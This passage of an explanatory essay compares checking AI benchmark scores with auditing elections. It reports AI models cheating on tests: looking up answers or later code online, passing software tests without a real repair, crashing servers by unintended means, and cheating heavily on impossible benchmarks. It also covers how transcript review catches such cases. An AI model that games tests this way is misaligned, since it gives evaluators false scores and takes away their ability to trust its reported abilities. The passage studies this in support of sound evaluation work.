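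An honest score can also look false if the evaluator uses different settings. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It had been running a software benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered this only by reading logs the others had published.

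Even the stated time limit can change a score. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with the longer limit, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. An evaluator who reran a developer's test and changed only this limit could wrongly conclude that the developer had exaggerated its score.

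### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is a log of what a model wrote and did during a test, and it relates to a score much as the ballot order in Vlasikha relates to a vote total. CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating and published the results in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman count a model as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works in practice.

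CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave each one to several AI reviewers, along with the intended solution and examples of cheating (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and an average of at least 5 counted as a detection. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently succeeded.

| Benchmark | What some models did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
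|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Got past the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These rates are minimums, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. They also average over differences between models. CAISI found five runs in which a model got past the software tests without a real repair, and all five came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Across five models with 498 tasks each, that is a rate of 0.2%, but it raised o4-mini's score by one percentage point. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

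Evaluators can avoid relying on reviewers by setting tasks that nobody can solve honestly. NIST describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. The right score on these is zero, so every success is cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These tests measure how often a model cheats when it can't succeed honestly, which may be much more often than on ordinary tasks.

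Cole and colleagues used AI reviewers to read all 2,912 trials in OWE-Bench (eight attempts by each of 14 models at each of the 26 tasks) and checked the reported problems by hand. They found attempts to cheat in 38 trials, or 1.3%. Eight of those trials had earned points, so the researchers set their scores to zero. This changed no model's rank and lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

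That is reassuring about the overall ranking, but less so about models with close scores. Each trial is 1/208 of a model's average, so one undetected cheat with a perfect score could raise that average by up to 0.48 points, more than the 0.4 points between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. People checked the cases the reviewers flagged, which removes false accusations but does not show how many cases the reviewers missed.

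Cheating can raise scores much more on badly protected tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that near-perfect scores were possible on most of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Transcripts are also useful for safety evaluations, where a low score can have several causes. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use among the runs it examined. If a model failed a hacking task because its tools did not work, the failure is not evidence that it lacks the ability. A reader of the transcript may quickly see the cause, which a published failure rate can't show.

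Contamination is much harder to see in a transcript, because a model that has memorized an answer can write out a plausible solution, and the transcript will look as if the model had solved the problem.

### Who controls the second record

A second record loses much of its value if the party under suspicion chooses which parts outsiders see. In Venezuela's 2004 recall referendum, the electoral council selected 1% of the ballot boxes for a hand count. According to Kronick, the sample was not random, so the count could not rule out fraud in the other 99%. This is why Venezuela later began opening about half the boxes, chosen at the polling places.

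AI developers could create the same problem by choosing which transcripts to publish. CAISI suggests releasing a representative subset when an evaluator needs to keep some questions secret. That helps only if an outsider picks the subset and it is large enough. A random sample of 100 transcripts from OWE-Bench would miss all eight successful cheats about three-quarters of the time.

Evaluators also need access to the model. If it is unreleased, the developer decides who can test it, for how long and in which version. The version matters because it may differ from the one released, as when Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena that people could not download.

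The owners of independent tests have interests of their own. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and also reported scores on it. Mercor, the company behind OWE-Bench, recruits the experts who write such tasks, so it benefits if developers think they need more of these tasks. Mercor also used four models to identify and reject tasks that were too easy for leading models. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter can disadvantage the models used in it. The four included GPT-6 Astra, which came second, but not Claude Fable 5.2, which beat it by 10.4 points. This may explain some of the lead, though the four also included an earlier version of Fable.

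Finally, people can forge or destroy a second record. The bags in Vlasikha had matching numbers because someone had obtained duplicates, and police later threw away some of the used bags. In Venezuela, Kronick worried that the government might publish its own complete set of tally sheets, with invented figures that no statistical test could detect. The best evidence for deciding between two sets would be the hand-count forms, which poll workers fill in with a pen and all the witnesses sign. Forging thousands of them would take time, and many witnesses could recognize a false one.

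A transcript has no such protection. A developer could edit the text file or have a model write a convincing fake. An evaluator who runs the test and saves the log does not have to trust the developer's copy.
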